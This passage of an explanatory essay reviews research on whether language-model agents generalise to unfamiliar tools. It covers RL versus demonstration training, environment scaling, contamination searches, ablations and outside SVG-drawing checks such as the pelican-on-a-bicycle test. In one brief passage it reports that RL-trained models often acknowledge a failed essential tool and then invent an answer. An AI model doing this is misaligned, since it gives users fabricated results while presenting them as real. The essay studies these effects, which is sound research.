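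Changes to the user's request had the opposite effect. Padding the request with irrelevant text lowered the RL-trained model's score by 30 points and the other model's by 7.

The drop of 50.4 for a forbidden tool is a relative drop. When the tool for adult ticket prices was forbidden, the score of the model trained on demonstrations fell from 82.3% to 40.8%. When the order of tools was reversed, that model lost about 43 points according to the detailed results, but the paper's summary table gives 28. Partway through training on demonstrations, after 200 to 600 steps, the model scored between 13% and 17% with the reversed order, below the untrained model's 20.2%.

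The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The demonstrations contained only successful runs in which every tool worked. During RL, the model made mistakes and received error codes, so it also practised recovering from errors. When Lv and colleagues added failures and altered names to the demonstrations, the relative drop on the replacement-tool test shrank from 45% to about 5%. Much of RL's advantage on that test may have come from the wider range of situations the model encountered.

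RL also failed to prepare the model for unsolvable tasks, because every training task had an answer. When an essential tool failed and there was no alternative, the RL-trained model often acknowledged the failure and then invented an answer. The model trained on demonstrations declined to answer in only 0.2% of such cases, but this rose to 99.6% after the researchers added examples of unsolvable tasks.

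Demonstrations from a wider range of environments can also improve performance on outside tests. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes a program that generates practice environments. Training on demonstrations from those environments raised three models' average scores on three separate tests of tool use by 4.3 to 11.6 points, and RL then raised them further.

Demonstrations also seem to protect the skills they cover during later RL, but leave other skills more exposed. Liu and colleagues ran RL in WebShop on two starting models, one without demonstrations and one whose demonstrations included ALFWorld but not Sokoban. The ALFWorld score fell by 58% for the model without demonstrations and by 22% for the model with them. The Sokoban score rose by 2% without demonstrations and fell by 36% with them.

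### What RL adds to a model

A higher score after RL may mean that the model can solve more tasks or that it solves the same tasks more reliably. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated these in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* by measuring how often the model succeeded on a single try and how often it succeeded at least once in eight tries.

These experiments tested each of four small open models in the environment it was trained in, so the results concern learning in an unfamiliar environment more than transfer to a new one. The measure of familiarity was how predictable the environment's text was to a model before training. The text of ALFWorld and WebShop was fairly predictable. The boards of Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake (a game about crossing an icy grid) looked like strings of odd symbols and were much less predictable.

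RL raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's one-try success rate in Sokoban from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered its rate of success within eight tries from 47.3% to 34.0%. In FrozenLake, the one-try rate rose from 17.2% to 22.1% and the eight-try rate fell from 49.2% to 30.7%. Across all four models and these two games, the one-try rate rose in all eight cases and the eight-try rate fell in six. In ALFWorld and WebShop, both rates rose.

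If every try succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in eight would be

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>.

For *p* = 0.256 this is about 0.91, far above the 0.34 that Chen and colleagues measured. After training, the model usually solved a given puzzle repeatedly or failed it every time. Ten successes on one puzzle would therefore be little better evidence than one success that the model could solve a different puzzle.

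Part of the difficulty came from how the board was written. When the researchers added the coordinates of the player, box and target in words, the one-try success rate after RL rose from 25.6% to 52.7%. Random coordinates in the same format did not help. Training the model to predict the next board before RL raised the rate further, to 59.8%. But a model that learned Sokoban this way scored 15.9% in FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%. Small differences like this one mean little, because Chen and colleagues ran most experiments only once.

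Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, offer a more hopeful account of what RL adds. They studied models that control a computer by typing commands in a terminal. They hypothesise that models learn individual skills, such as searching files or running tests, from pretraining and demonstrations. RL would then mainly develop habits for choosing and combining those skills, such as inspecting the files before acting or abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits could help with tasks unlike any in the training.

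To test this, they compared an 8-billion-weight model's runs on 589 tasks before and after RL. Another model, GPT-5.4, recorded which of 60 skills appeared in each run. Skills that tended to appear together before RL still did so afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of runs. The pattern of which tasks used similar sets of skills changed much more, with a correlation of 0.27. After RL, the model seemed to use roughly the same skills in new combinations.

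Given one successful and one failed run, a predictor of success based on the model's habits ranked the successful run higher 74% of the time. A predictor based on the list of skills did so about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. A list of skills shows only which skills appeared, not how well the model used them, so RL could have improved individual skills without changing the list. A habit can also accompany success without causing it, as one of the team's experiments suggests. Checking the work before finishing was among the best predictors of success, but when the team rewarded checking directly, the model checked more often and its overall score did not improve, although penalising repetition did help.

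If Yao and colleagues are right, it is hard to say where a family ends. A model that learned to check its results while repairing software might use the same habit with a drawing program, even if it had never practised drawing. It would still need to get some knowledge of geometry and the program's commands from elsewhere.

### How many environments, and how varied

Developers sometimes call any increase in practice material "environment scaling". *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that the term covers more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with different rules. Giving a model a thousand more bicycles to draw in one drawing program would add tasks, while giving it a program in which the pen moves differently would add a new world.

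In one of the larger experiments, *Agent-World* (2026) trained models in 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them on four outside sets of tool-use tasks. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and the score on a web search test rose from 7% to 47%. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, with scores rising more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85.

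The gain in these curves may come from varied practice teaching a model to handle tools in general. But a larger collection is also more likely to include something close to the test, so the gain may come from similar training instead. The flattening curve fits both explanations. To separate them, an experimenter could remove the environments most similar to the test and repeat the training.

Yao and colleagues came closer to separating generalisation from the effect of similar training by leaving some subjects out of RL. They sorted their terminal environments into eight subjects and held back about 300 tasks for testing. A model trained on demonstrations but without RL solved 32.3% of these tasks. RL on all eight subjects raised the figure to 53.9%, and RL on four raised it to 53.6%. RL on only debugging and system administration, about 800 environments in total, raised it to 49.2%. That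 last model's success on data-processing tasks rose from 29.2% to 47.7%, although its RL had included no data-processing tasks.

Training on two subjects therefore gave most of the benefit of training on eight. But every task used the same terminal and harness and came from the same collection, so this is transfer within a family of tools. It doesn't show whether the model would get better at using a spreadsheet. Using fewer subjects also meant using fewer training tasks, so the small loss could come from having fewer tasks or less varied ones.

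The quality of the environments can matter more than their number. Yao and colleagues judged that over 60% of an existing collection of terminal environments had faults such as unreliable graders. They removed the faulty ones and trained models of 2 to 27 billion weights on fewer than 30% of the original environments. On two outside tests, the average gains from RL were 106% and 30% larger than with the full collection.

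*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) offers some evidence that varied training problems improve results outside the subject they cover. It compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 20,000 synthetic programming problems, spread over four kinds of environment, with the same model trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The synthetic set led to better results on mathematics tests, despite being smaller. The two sets differed in origin as well as variety, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

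The kind of variety in the training examples seems to matter as much as the amount. Lv and colleagues tested each of their additions to the demonstrations separately. Examples of unexpected replies nearly eliminated the drop in performance when a tool's reply named a replacement, but did almost nothing to help the model decline unsolvable tasks. Examples of unsolvable tasks fixed the second problem but did little for the first. Altered tool names helped with forbidden tools and with the reversed order, although the added examples did not reverse any order. Variety mostly helped with the kinds of change it included, and occasionally with others.

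### How new the held-out environments were

Researchers who keep an environment out of their own training still can't remove it from the pretraining of a model they downloaded. BabyAI (2018), ALFWorld (2021) and WebShop (2022) all predate the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which came out in 2024, so the models' pretraining data may well have included descriptions of these environments, their code or even worked examples. Sokoban and Sudoku are much older, and their rules are widely available online, even if a particular text version of the board is unfamiliar to a model.

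The baseline deals with part of this problem. If a score rises after training on other environments, that training caused the rise, whatever the model knew before. But the training may have helped the model use knowledge it already had. A model that has read about WebShop may fail at first because it writes commands badly, and practice with any tool could correct that. The same practice might not help with a tool that was also absent from pretraining.

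The models are also small. Most have between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, and the largest has 27 billion. Leading models start with more knowledge and may transfer more from the same practice, but they may also have less to gain because they already do well. Practice in BabyAI helped a 3B model in WebShop and harmed a 7B one, so it would be rash to extend any single result to a model many times larger.

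Most of the experiments also involve only four or five environments, while leading labs train on far larger and more varied collections. The model trained in 1,978 environments comes closest to this, but its improvement is the hardest to attribute to general ability. Labs can run the same kind of experiment on their own models, and they sometimes publish the results.

For the drawing program, a researcher could train an open model on several pen programs, hold out another with different rules, and measure how much the training helped on the held-out program. That would give a realistic estimate of how much family training can help a model of that size. It would not show whether the developer of a commercial model had used such training, because the experiment doesn't examine that model's data.

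## Searching the training data and removing what is similar

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for the tool, or for tasks like the ones in the test. The simplest method is to look for matching text. Researchers can also look for text with the same meaning, estimate which training examples influenced an answer, or remove the similar material and retrain the model. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones generally need more computation.

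Few developers let outsiders use any of these methods. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with tests, and that outsiders can't measure the overlap without the data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models.

### Matching exact text

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in the training data. To find exact copies, a program cuts each test item into short overlapping pieces and looks for the same pieces in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions of this method that developers have published. OpenAI, for example, looked for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The method takes little enough computing power to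 use on an enormous collection, and a long match is hard to explain by chance.

Even developers who run such checks can miss exact copies. Spiesberger's team searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. In the RL data, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic puzzles. Olmo 3's score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during RL, and the researchers think the copies probably caused the rise. But an earlier training stage had raised the score from 18% to 28.4%, and they could find no copies in its data, so some of the later gain may also have been general improvement. The Olmo developers have since fixed the error.

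Exact matching fails when the same task is worded differently. A search for "forward(40)" would miss a drawing program in which the same command is "P 40".

### A memorised mathematics test

A model's output sometimes reveals that its training data contained a particular text, even when outsiders can't search that data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this to explain other researchers' finding that RL improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the rewards were random. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so Qwen couldn't have learned mathematics from them.

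Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. They checked whether it finished the question word for word and whether it reached the correct answer. They repeated this on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems.

| Problems | Model | Finished the question exactly | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
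| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Skill at mathematics doesn't help anyone guess the missing 40% of a question word for word, so Qwen must have trained on many of the MATH-500 problems, probably with their solutions.

The researchers then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers, so that no copy could have existed when Qwen was trained. They ran RL on 700 problems of 5 steps, and separately on 700 of 10 steps, keeping 300 of each for validation. The answers often have many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for near misses. For a model's answer *a* and the correct answer *b*, the reward was

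*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + *ε*), 1),

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100 and the model answers 100.4, the reward is about 0.80.

With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. Qwen therefore learned something from the correct rewards, but the training was narrow, because the validation problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

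Wu and colleagues suggest how random rewards can bring out a memorised answer. GRPO limits how far an update can move the probability of each piece of text, in this case to within 20% of its old value. For a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes in both directions roughly cancel. For a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random rewards therefore tend to make text that is already likely, such as a memorised solution, even more likely.

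The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence than the partial questions, because it changed the kind of mathematics and the reward as well as removing the contamination. Some of the original gain also came from the prompt format. The Qwen base model did much worse when questions came in a chat format, and much of the improvement from RL only brought it back to its score without that format.

### Matching meaning

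To find reworded tasks, researchers turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compare two lists *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's data from the stages after pretraining and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each test item, they took matches from the most similar 0.1% of the data and used a language model to judge whether each was equivalent to the item. They counted a training example as equivalent if it set the same task, set a broader task that included it, or supplied the idea needed to solve it. Judging equivalence separately matters because similar texts can require different solutions. Even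 among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85% were equivalent.

They searched the training data for equivalents of programming problems from two sets. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. None of the standard methods they ran for removing contamination detected more than 6.5% of these matching pairs. All the methods together detected 10.9% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

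The 100% for MBPP is less serious than it seems. One of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time, so any large collection of code will contain examples. The Codeforces figure is more surprising and probably too low. In a check against human labels, the language model missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training example covered a broader task.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on such equivalents helps with problems that have no equivalent in the training data. They used MBPP, a programming test, and 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning test. They split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of one half, and measured accuracy on both halves. The table also gives results for HumanEval, another programming test, after the MBPP training.

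| Training material | MuSR, practised half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, practised half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Equivalents | 85.8% | 86.2% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar text, not equivalent | – | 68.6% | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved as much on the half it hadn't practised as on the half it had, so it can't just have memorised answers. Practice with 125 mysteries seems to have taught it how to solve this kind of mystery. The researchers call a gain that extends to the rest of a test but not to other tests "shallow generalization". For MuSR, their evidence that the gain stops there is weak, because the comparison test was so hard that Olmo 3 was close to guessing before and after. On MBPP, the gain also extended to another test, HumanEval.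 On ZebraLogic, training on equivalents gave no clear benefit, and one kind lowered the score. The training answers also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, which may account for part of the gains.

The team then tried a smaller amount, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with equivalents of MuSR mysteries, four for each practised mystery. For Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, accuracy on the other half of the mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the equivalents. For Olmo 3, this was partly because the comparison model got worse during training. The team chose four per 10,000 because they estimated that an MBPP exercise naturally has equivalents at that rate. However, they had found no natural equivalents of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, and 5% of a training set is a large share for one kind of puzzle.

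Developers can also choose training data that favours a test without including equivalents of its examples. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking web documents by their similarity to test examples and training on the best matches. Even the top documents had a similarity of only about 0.5, so a search for equivalents would probably find few in such a collection, although the developer chose the documents with the test in mind.

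### Estimating which examples influenced an answer

A training example can resemble a test item and have no effect on the model, or look quite different and have a large one. Influence estimation is an attempt to measure the effect directly, without retraining. For any text, a program can compute the gradient, which is the direction in which each of the model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely. If a training example's gradient points the same way as the gradient for the model's answer, training on the example should have made the answer more likely. One common method, TracIn, multiplies the two gradients together at several points during training and adds up the results:

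influence = Σ<sub>t</sub> *η<sub>t</sub>* × (*g*<sub>example,t</sub> · *g*<sub>answer,t</sub>),

where *η<sub>t</sub>* is the size of the training step at point *t*.

A large gradient can dominate this sum. For instance, a model might have two weights and give an answer whose gradient is (2, 1). An example with the gradient (2, 1) points in the same direction and scores 5. An example with the gradient (10, −5) points in a different direction but scores 15. Researchers can correct for this by using the cosine similarity instead, which is 1 for the first example and 0.6 for the second.

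*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of analysis to pretraining documents. Work on RL is newer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls attribution for RL a critical gap and proposes using influence scores to filter out practice runs with faulty reasoning.

The scores are hard to check because the true cause of a behaviour is usually unknown. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) got around this by planting a known cause. He first trained a small Qwen model on ten examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to the made-up reply "QZXBT". He then gave a bonus to some of the attempts that contained the reply during the first 200 of 1,000 RL steps. A good method should pick out the attempts that received the bonus.

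About 9% of the attempts had a bonus. Across three training runs, the influence methods picked these out with a precision of about 38 to 42%, but ranking attempts by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did almost exactly as well. Because every attempt within a step shared one gradient, the methods had mostly identified the steps at which the model changed. When Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each attempt, the results varied between training runs, and even between two sets of attempts from the same trained model.

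In a closely related set-up, removing the attempts with a bonus and retraining gave a much clearer result. The model's use of the planted reply fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect. These figures come from only 20 test prompts, so a 15-point drop is a difference of three prompts. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several larger studies that also found that influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the training data. The estimates may help suggest what to remove, but they can't replace removing it and retraining the model.

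### Removing similar material and retraining

An ablation repeats the training with one part left out. If a developer removes all the drawing tasks and the model's score with a drawing program stays high, those tasks weren't necessary for that score. Deciding what counts as similar is the hard part, as two studies of an image model showed.

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the web, is good at recognising objects in sketches. Its training images include sketches, so this success may not be the out-of-distribution generalisation it seemed to be when researchers compared CLIP with models trained only on photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) tests whether those sketches explain CLIP's success.

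For each test sketch, researchers found the closest match in ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly photographs. They then deleted every image in CLIP's training data that was closer to the sketch than that match, which removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy on photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. The researchers concluded that highly similar training images could not be the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy on the sketches.

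They also pointed out a gap in their method. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and other objects in the training data. They did not try to remove all sketches because they saw no clear way to define the category.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 training images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or unclear cases. They used these images to train and test classifiers that could sort the rest. Using the classifiers, they found around 11 million renditions still in the reduced collection from 2023. They then trained CLIP on collections of about 57 million images with different contents.

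| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, and putting some back restored it. The 2023 result still holds for near-copies, but it no longer supports the idea that CLIP learned to recognise drawings mainly from photographs. In the terms used for tools, the 2023 experiment removed narrow training but left the family in place. Some ability carried over from photographs, since the remaining accuracy of 17.8% is far above what guessing among hundreds of categories would give.

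A developer could run both experiments on the drawing program by first removing that program's own tasks, then every task in which a model draws by writing commands, and retraining after each removal. The score after the second removal would estimate the chance of success without similar training, for which the earlier calculation used an illustrative 0.3. A third run should remove the same amount of unrelated material instead, to check whether any drop comes just from having less data.

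The developer would still have to decide what belongs to the family, for example whether to include code for plotting charts. Retraining a leading model from scratch would also be extremely expensive. Repeating only the RL stage is cheaper, and Yao and colleagues did roughly this when they left out most subjects of their terminal tasks. But the model then keeps whatever it learned about drawing in pretraining.

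### Giving every model the same practice

Instead of removing practice, a researcher can give it to every model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 pretrained models. They used two tests: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

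*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c<sub>e</sub>*) + *θN* + *r*.

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* the computing power used in pretraining, *c<sub>e</sub>* the point where accuracy starts to rise above guessing, and *r* the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

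The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before retesting it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before retesting it on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. The models' rankings also changed, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K.

Two further checks support the idea that the newer models' advantage came from more training on similar tasks. In the first, giving only some of the older models this kind of training created a gap like the original one, and giving it to all of them closed the gap. The second used two tests on which newer models had no advantage. Rewriting the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format produced an advantage, and training on other multiple-choice questions removed it. The training material only had to resemble the task, which is encouraging for anyone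 who wants to apply the method to tools.

A researcher could train several open models on the same thousand tasks in other pen programs, then compare them on the drawing program. The models' weights must be available, or their owner must offer a way to train them further, and someone has to build the practice tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that suitable material may be scarce or proprietary, and commercial training environments are often both.

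Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use a method that needs no separate training set. They train a model by RL on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model attempts each question several times and is rewarded for each attempt that matches its most common answer. Before this training, specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 27 points higher on average than the original model on mathematics tests. Afterwards, this lead almost vanished, though one version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

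Wang and Heckel read this as evidence that much of the original lead came from familiarity with the task. But this is the same Qwen model that could finish MATH-500 questions from memory, and MATH-500 was one of their tests. Some of its improvement may have been recall, although they found a similar pattern with Llama models. For drawings, the method would also need an automatic grader, because two good drawings of a bicycle are rarely identical and so there is no most common answer to reward.

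Equal practice has a more basic limitation, which is that it doesn't reveal why a model did well before the practice. Suppose one model draws well because it has practised with similar programs, and another draws just as well without such practice because it adapts quickly to new tools. A third model draws badly at first. After a thousand practice tasks, all three might reach the same score. Both early leads would then have vanished in the same way, though one came from similar training and the other from generalisation. Equal practice is still a fair way to choose a model that a company will train on its own software anyway.

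### Environments are programs

A search of text can easily miss a training environment. The task's wording may be as short as "draw a bicycle", while most of what the model learns comes from the program's responses and the grader. Many environments also generate tasks during training, so there is no fixed list to search. Spiesberger and colleagues note that their search did not cover synthetic data from RL environments.

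*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search closer to tool use. It compared 1,535 training tasks for models that use a computer terminal with 3,251 test items, looking for identical text, near-copies and similar meaning. The comparison used the full written instructions for each training task but excluded the tests' reference answers, private scoring criteria and expected outcomes. A training task and a test item with different wording could therefore require the same commands and be graded the same way without counting as a match.

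A better search would compare what the programs do. A researcher could take a successful run from a training environment, rename the commands, and replay it in the test program. If it still works, the model has in effect practised with the tested tool, even if the instructions look different. This test requires the environment's code as well as its written tasks.

Olmo 3's developers published a collection of 169,000 prompts for the RL stage of one version, which allowed outsiders to find the copied ZebraLogic puzzles. They could do this without running anything because a logic puzzle is complete as text. To make a similar search possible for a model that learned to operate software, the developers would also have to publish the software, the graders and the programs that generate tasks. The public collections of programming tasks built from GitHub do include tests that anyone can run, but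 many of the models that researchers train on them start from pretrained models such as Qwen, whose own training data is closed.

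## Drawing with code: a case tested from outside

Outsiders can't search the training data of leading commercial models, so they have to test a finished model to investigate why it draws well. The best-known test of this kind is to have the model draw a pelican riding a bicycle.

The model draws it in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a text format that describes an image as a list of shapes. For example, a circle with cx="150", cy="300" and r="60" has its centre 150 units from the left edge and 300 from the top, and a radius of 60. A browser turns the list into a picture. The model usually writes the whole list without seeing the result, so it has to work out from text alone where the pedals go and whether the bird's feet reach them. Every large model is familiar with the format because the web is full of SVG files, but the picture was unusual when the test began.

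### The pelican on a bicycle

For several years, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, has given each major new model the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". It began as a joke but became so well known that readers kept asking how he knew the labs weren't training for it.

Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that a lab that did this would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would show that the lab had trained for the pelican. He added that even the best models still drew awful pelicans, so any such training was going badly. He also quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, "we do not hill climb on svg art", where hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise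 its score on a task.

Willison's check would expose training on that one picture, but a model trained on SVG drawing in general would pass it. He had also announced the check publicly, so a lab could prepare for it by training on drawings of many animals on many vehicles. McLaughlin's denial is broader because it covers all SVG art, but it applies only to OpenAI and only up to November 2025.

That month Tom Gally tried more unusual pictures, giving nine leading models 30 prompts such as "an octopus operating a pipe organ" (Willison, 2025, *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark*). The results differed a lot. For a butterfly inspecting a steam engine, Gemini 3.0 Pro drew a detailed engine and DeepSeek V3.2 drew a floating brown pill. These results are useful for comparing models with each other, but detecting special training on the pelican would require comparing each model's pelican with its other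 drawings.

In February 2026 Google advertised better SVG animation as an improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that Jeff Dean, Google's Gemini lead, posted a video of animations that included a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car and a turtle doing a skateboard trick. These are the variations Willison had threatened to try. Google chose the examples, so they may be its best, but practice on the pelican alone probably doesn't explain them. They also show that Google cared about SVG drawing, which makes more general practice more likely.

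By November 2026 the drawings were no longer awful. In *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, the running collection of his tests, Willison (2026) describes a good pelican on a good bicycle from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its feet on the correct sides of the frame. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon added a sailor hat and a fish in a basket. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also drew a good one, although at its highest effort setting it used 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) on reasoning and never produced an image. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, drew a bicycle that didn't look as if it could steer. Willison wrote in October that Google was the only lab that he knew had invested specifically in SVG.

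A model can draw a better picture without any change in its training. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a plain pelican for about 4 cents at its "high" setting. At "xhigh", the same model wrote six times as much text, cost about 24 cents, and drew a pelican that Willison thought competitive with those of the more expensive Gemini 4 Neon.

*Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) reports that models released in the second half of 2026 were much better not only at SVG but at visual design in general, including web pages and 3D scenes made with Blender scripts. Greater general capability could explain this broad improvement, but so could developers paying for training in many kinds of design, and Kourabi and Patel had already reported growing spending on such training.

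### A grid of animals and vehicles

The most careful outside check so far is *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, July 2026). Castillo paired eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, including Willison's. Seven models, each from a different lab, drew each pair three times, producing 1,008 images.

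Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings. He reasoned that if a lab had trained its model for the test, the model should draw pelicans, bicycles or the combination better than their difficulty would suggest.

The famous combination, a pelican on a bicycle, ranked 42nd of 48. Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals, and all seven models drew cats, whales and raccoons better than pelicans. Bicycles came fifth among the six vehicles, just ahead of planes. Planes had an unfair disadvantage because some models read "plane" as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it.

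A low rank doesn't rule out special training, since pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw. A bicycle needs matching wheels, a frame that reaches both axles, handlebars, a seat and pedals, and the judge found at least one part missing or disconnected in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures. Castillo therefore used a regression to separate difficulty from each lab's particular strengths. In simplified notation, it splits the score of a drawing into

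score = *L* + *D* + *P* + *B* + *C* + random variation.

*L* is the lab's general level, and *D* is how easy the animal and vehicle are for all the labs. *P* is the lab's extra advantage on pelicans, *B* is its extra advantage on bicycles, and *C* is any further advantage it has on a pelican riding a bicycle. For example, suppose the labs average 3.4 on a pelican riding a bicycle. One lab usually scores 0.3 above average, but does 0.1 better than that on pelicans and 0.1 worse on bicycles, so its expected score is 3.7. If it scores 4.0, then *C* is 0.3.

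The pelican advantages ran from −0.11 to +0.14, and none was close to statistically significant. The bicycle advantages ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage on the famous pair, +0.35, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 12% of the time if the true advantage were zero.

Only the Gemini bicycle result passed the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.022. But Castillo ran 21 tests, so chance alone would produce about one false positive at that threshold. A standard correction for 21 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, which the Gemini result doesn't meet. SVG training would also be an odd explanation for the result, because it should help with boats as well as bicycles.

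Castillo's result is good evidence against a large boost from special practice, but only weak evidence against a small one, because the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on average, on a scale with only four points between worst and best. If practice had improved a lab's pelican on a bicycle by half a point, this experiment would probably not have detected it.

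The regression also compares each lab with the average lab, so if all seven had practised on the pelican, their scores would have risen together and the rise would have become part of *D*. The ranking is some evidence against this. The pelican pair combines a low-scoring animal with a low-scoring vehicle, and it finished near the bottom, as expected without special practice.

Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 drawings of the famous pair faced right, which was true of no other pair. But 81% of all bicycle pictures and 78% of all pelican pictures faced right, as did 19 of 21 herons on bicycles and 20 of 21 pelicans on scooters. If the famous pair's true rate were 19 in 21, all 21 drawings would face right about 12% of the time, and if it were 20 in 21, about 36% of the time. With 48 pairs in the grid, one unanimous result is unremarkable. The scenery wasn't unusual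 either. Nobody suspects the labs of training for flamingos on boats or cats on bicycles, yet every flamingo on a boat had a sun and 38% of the cats on bicycles had a basket.

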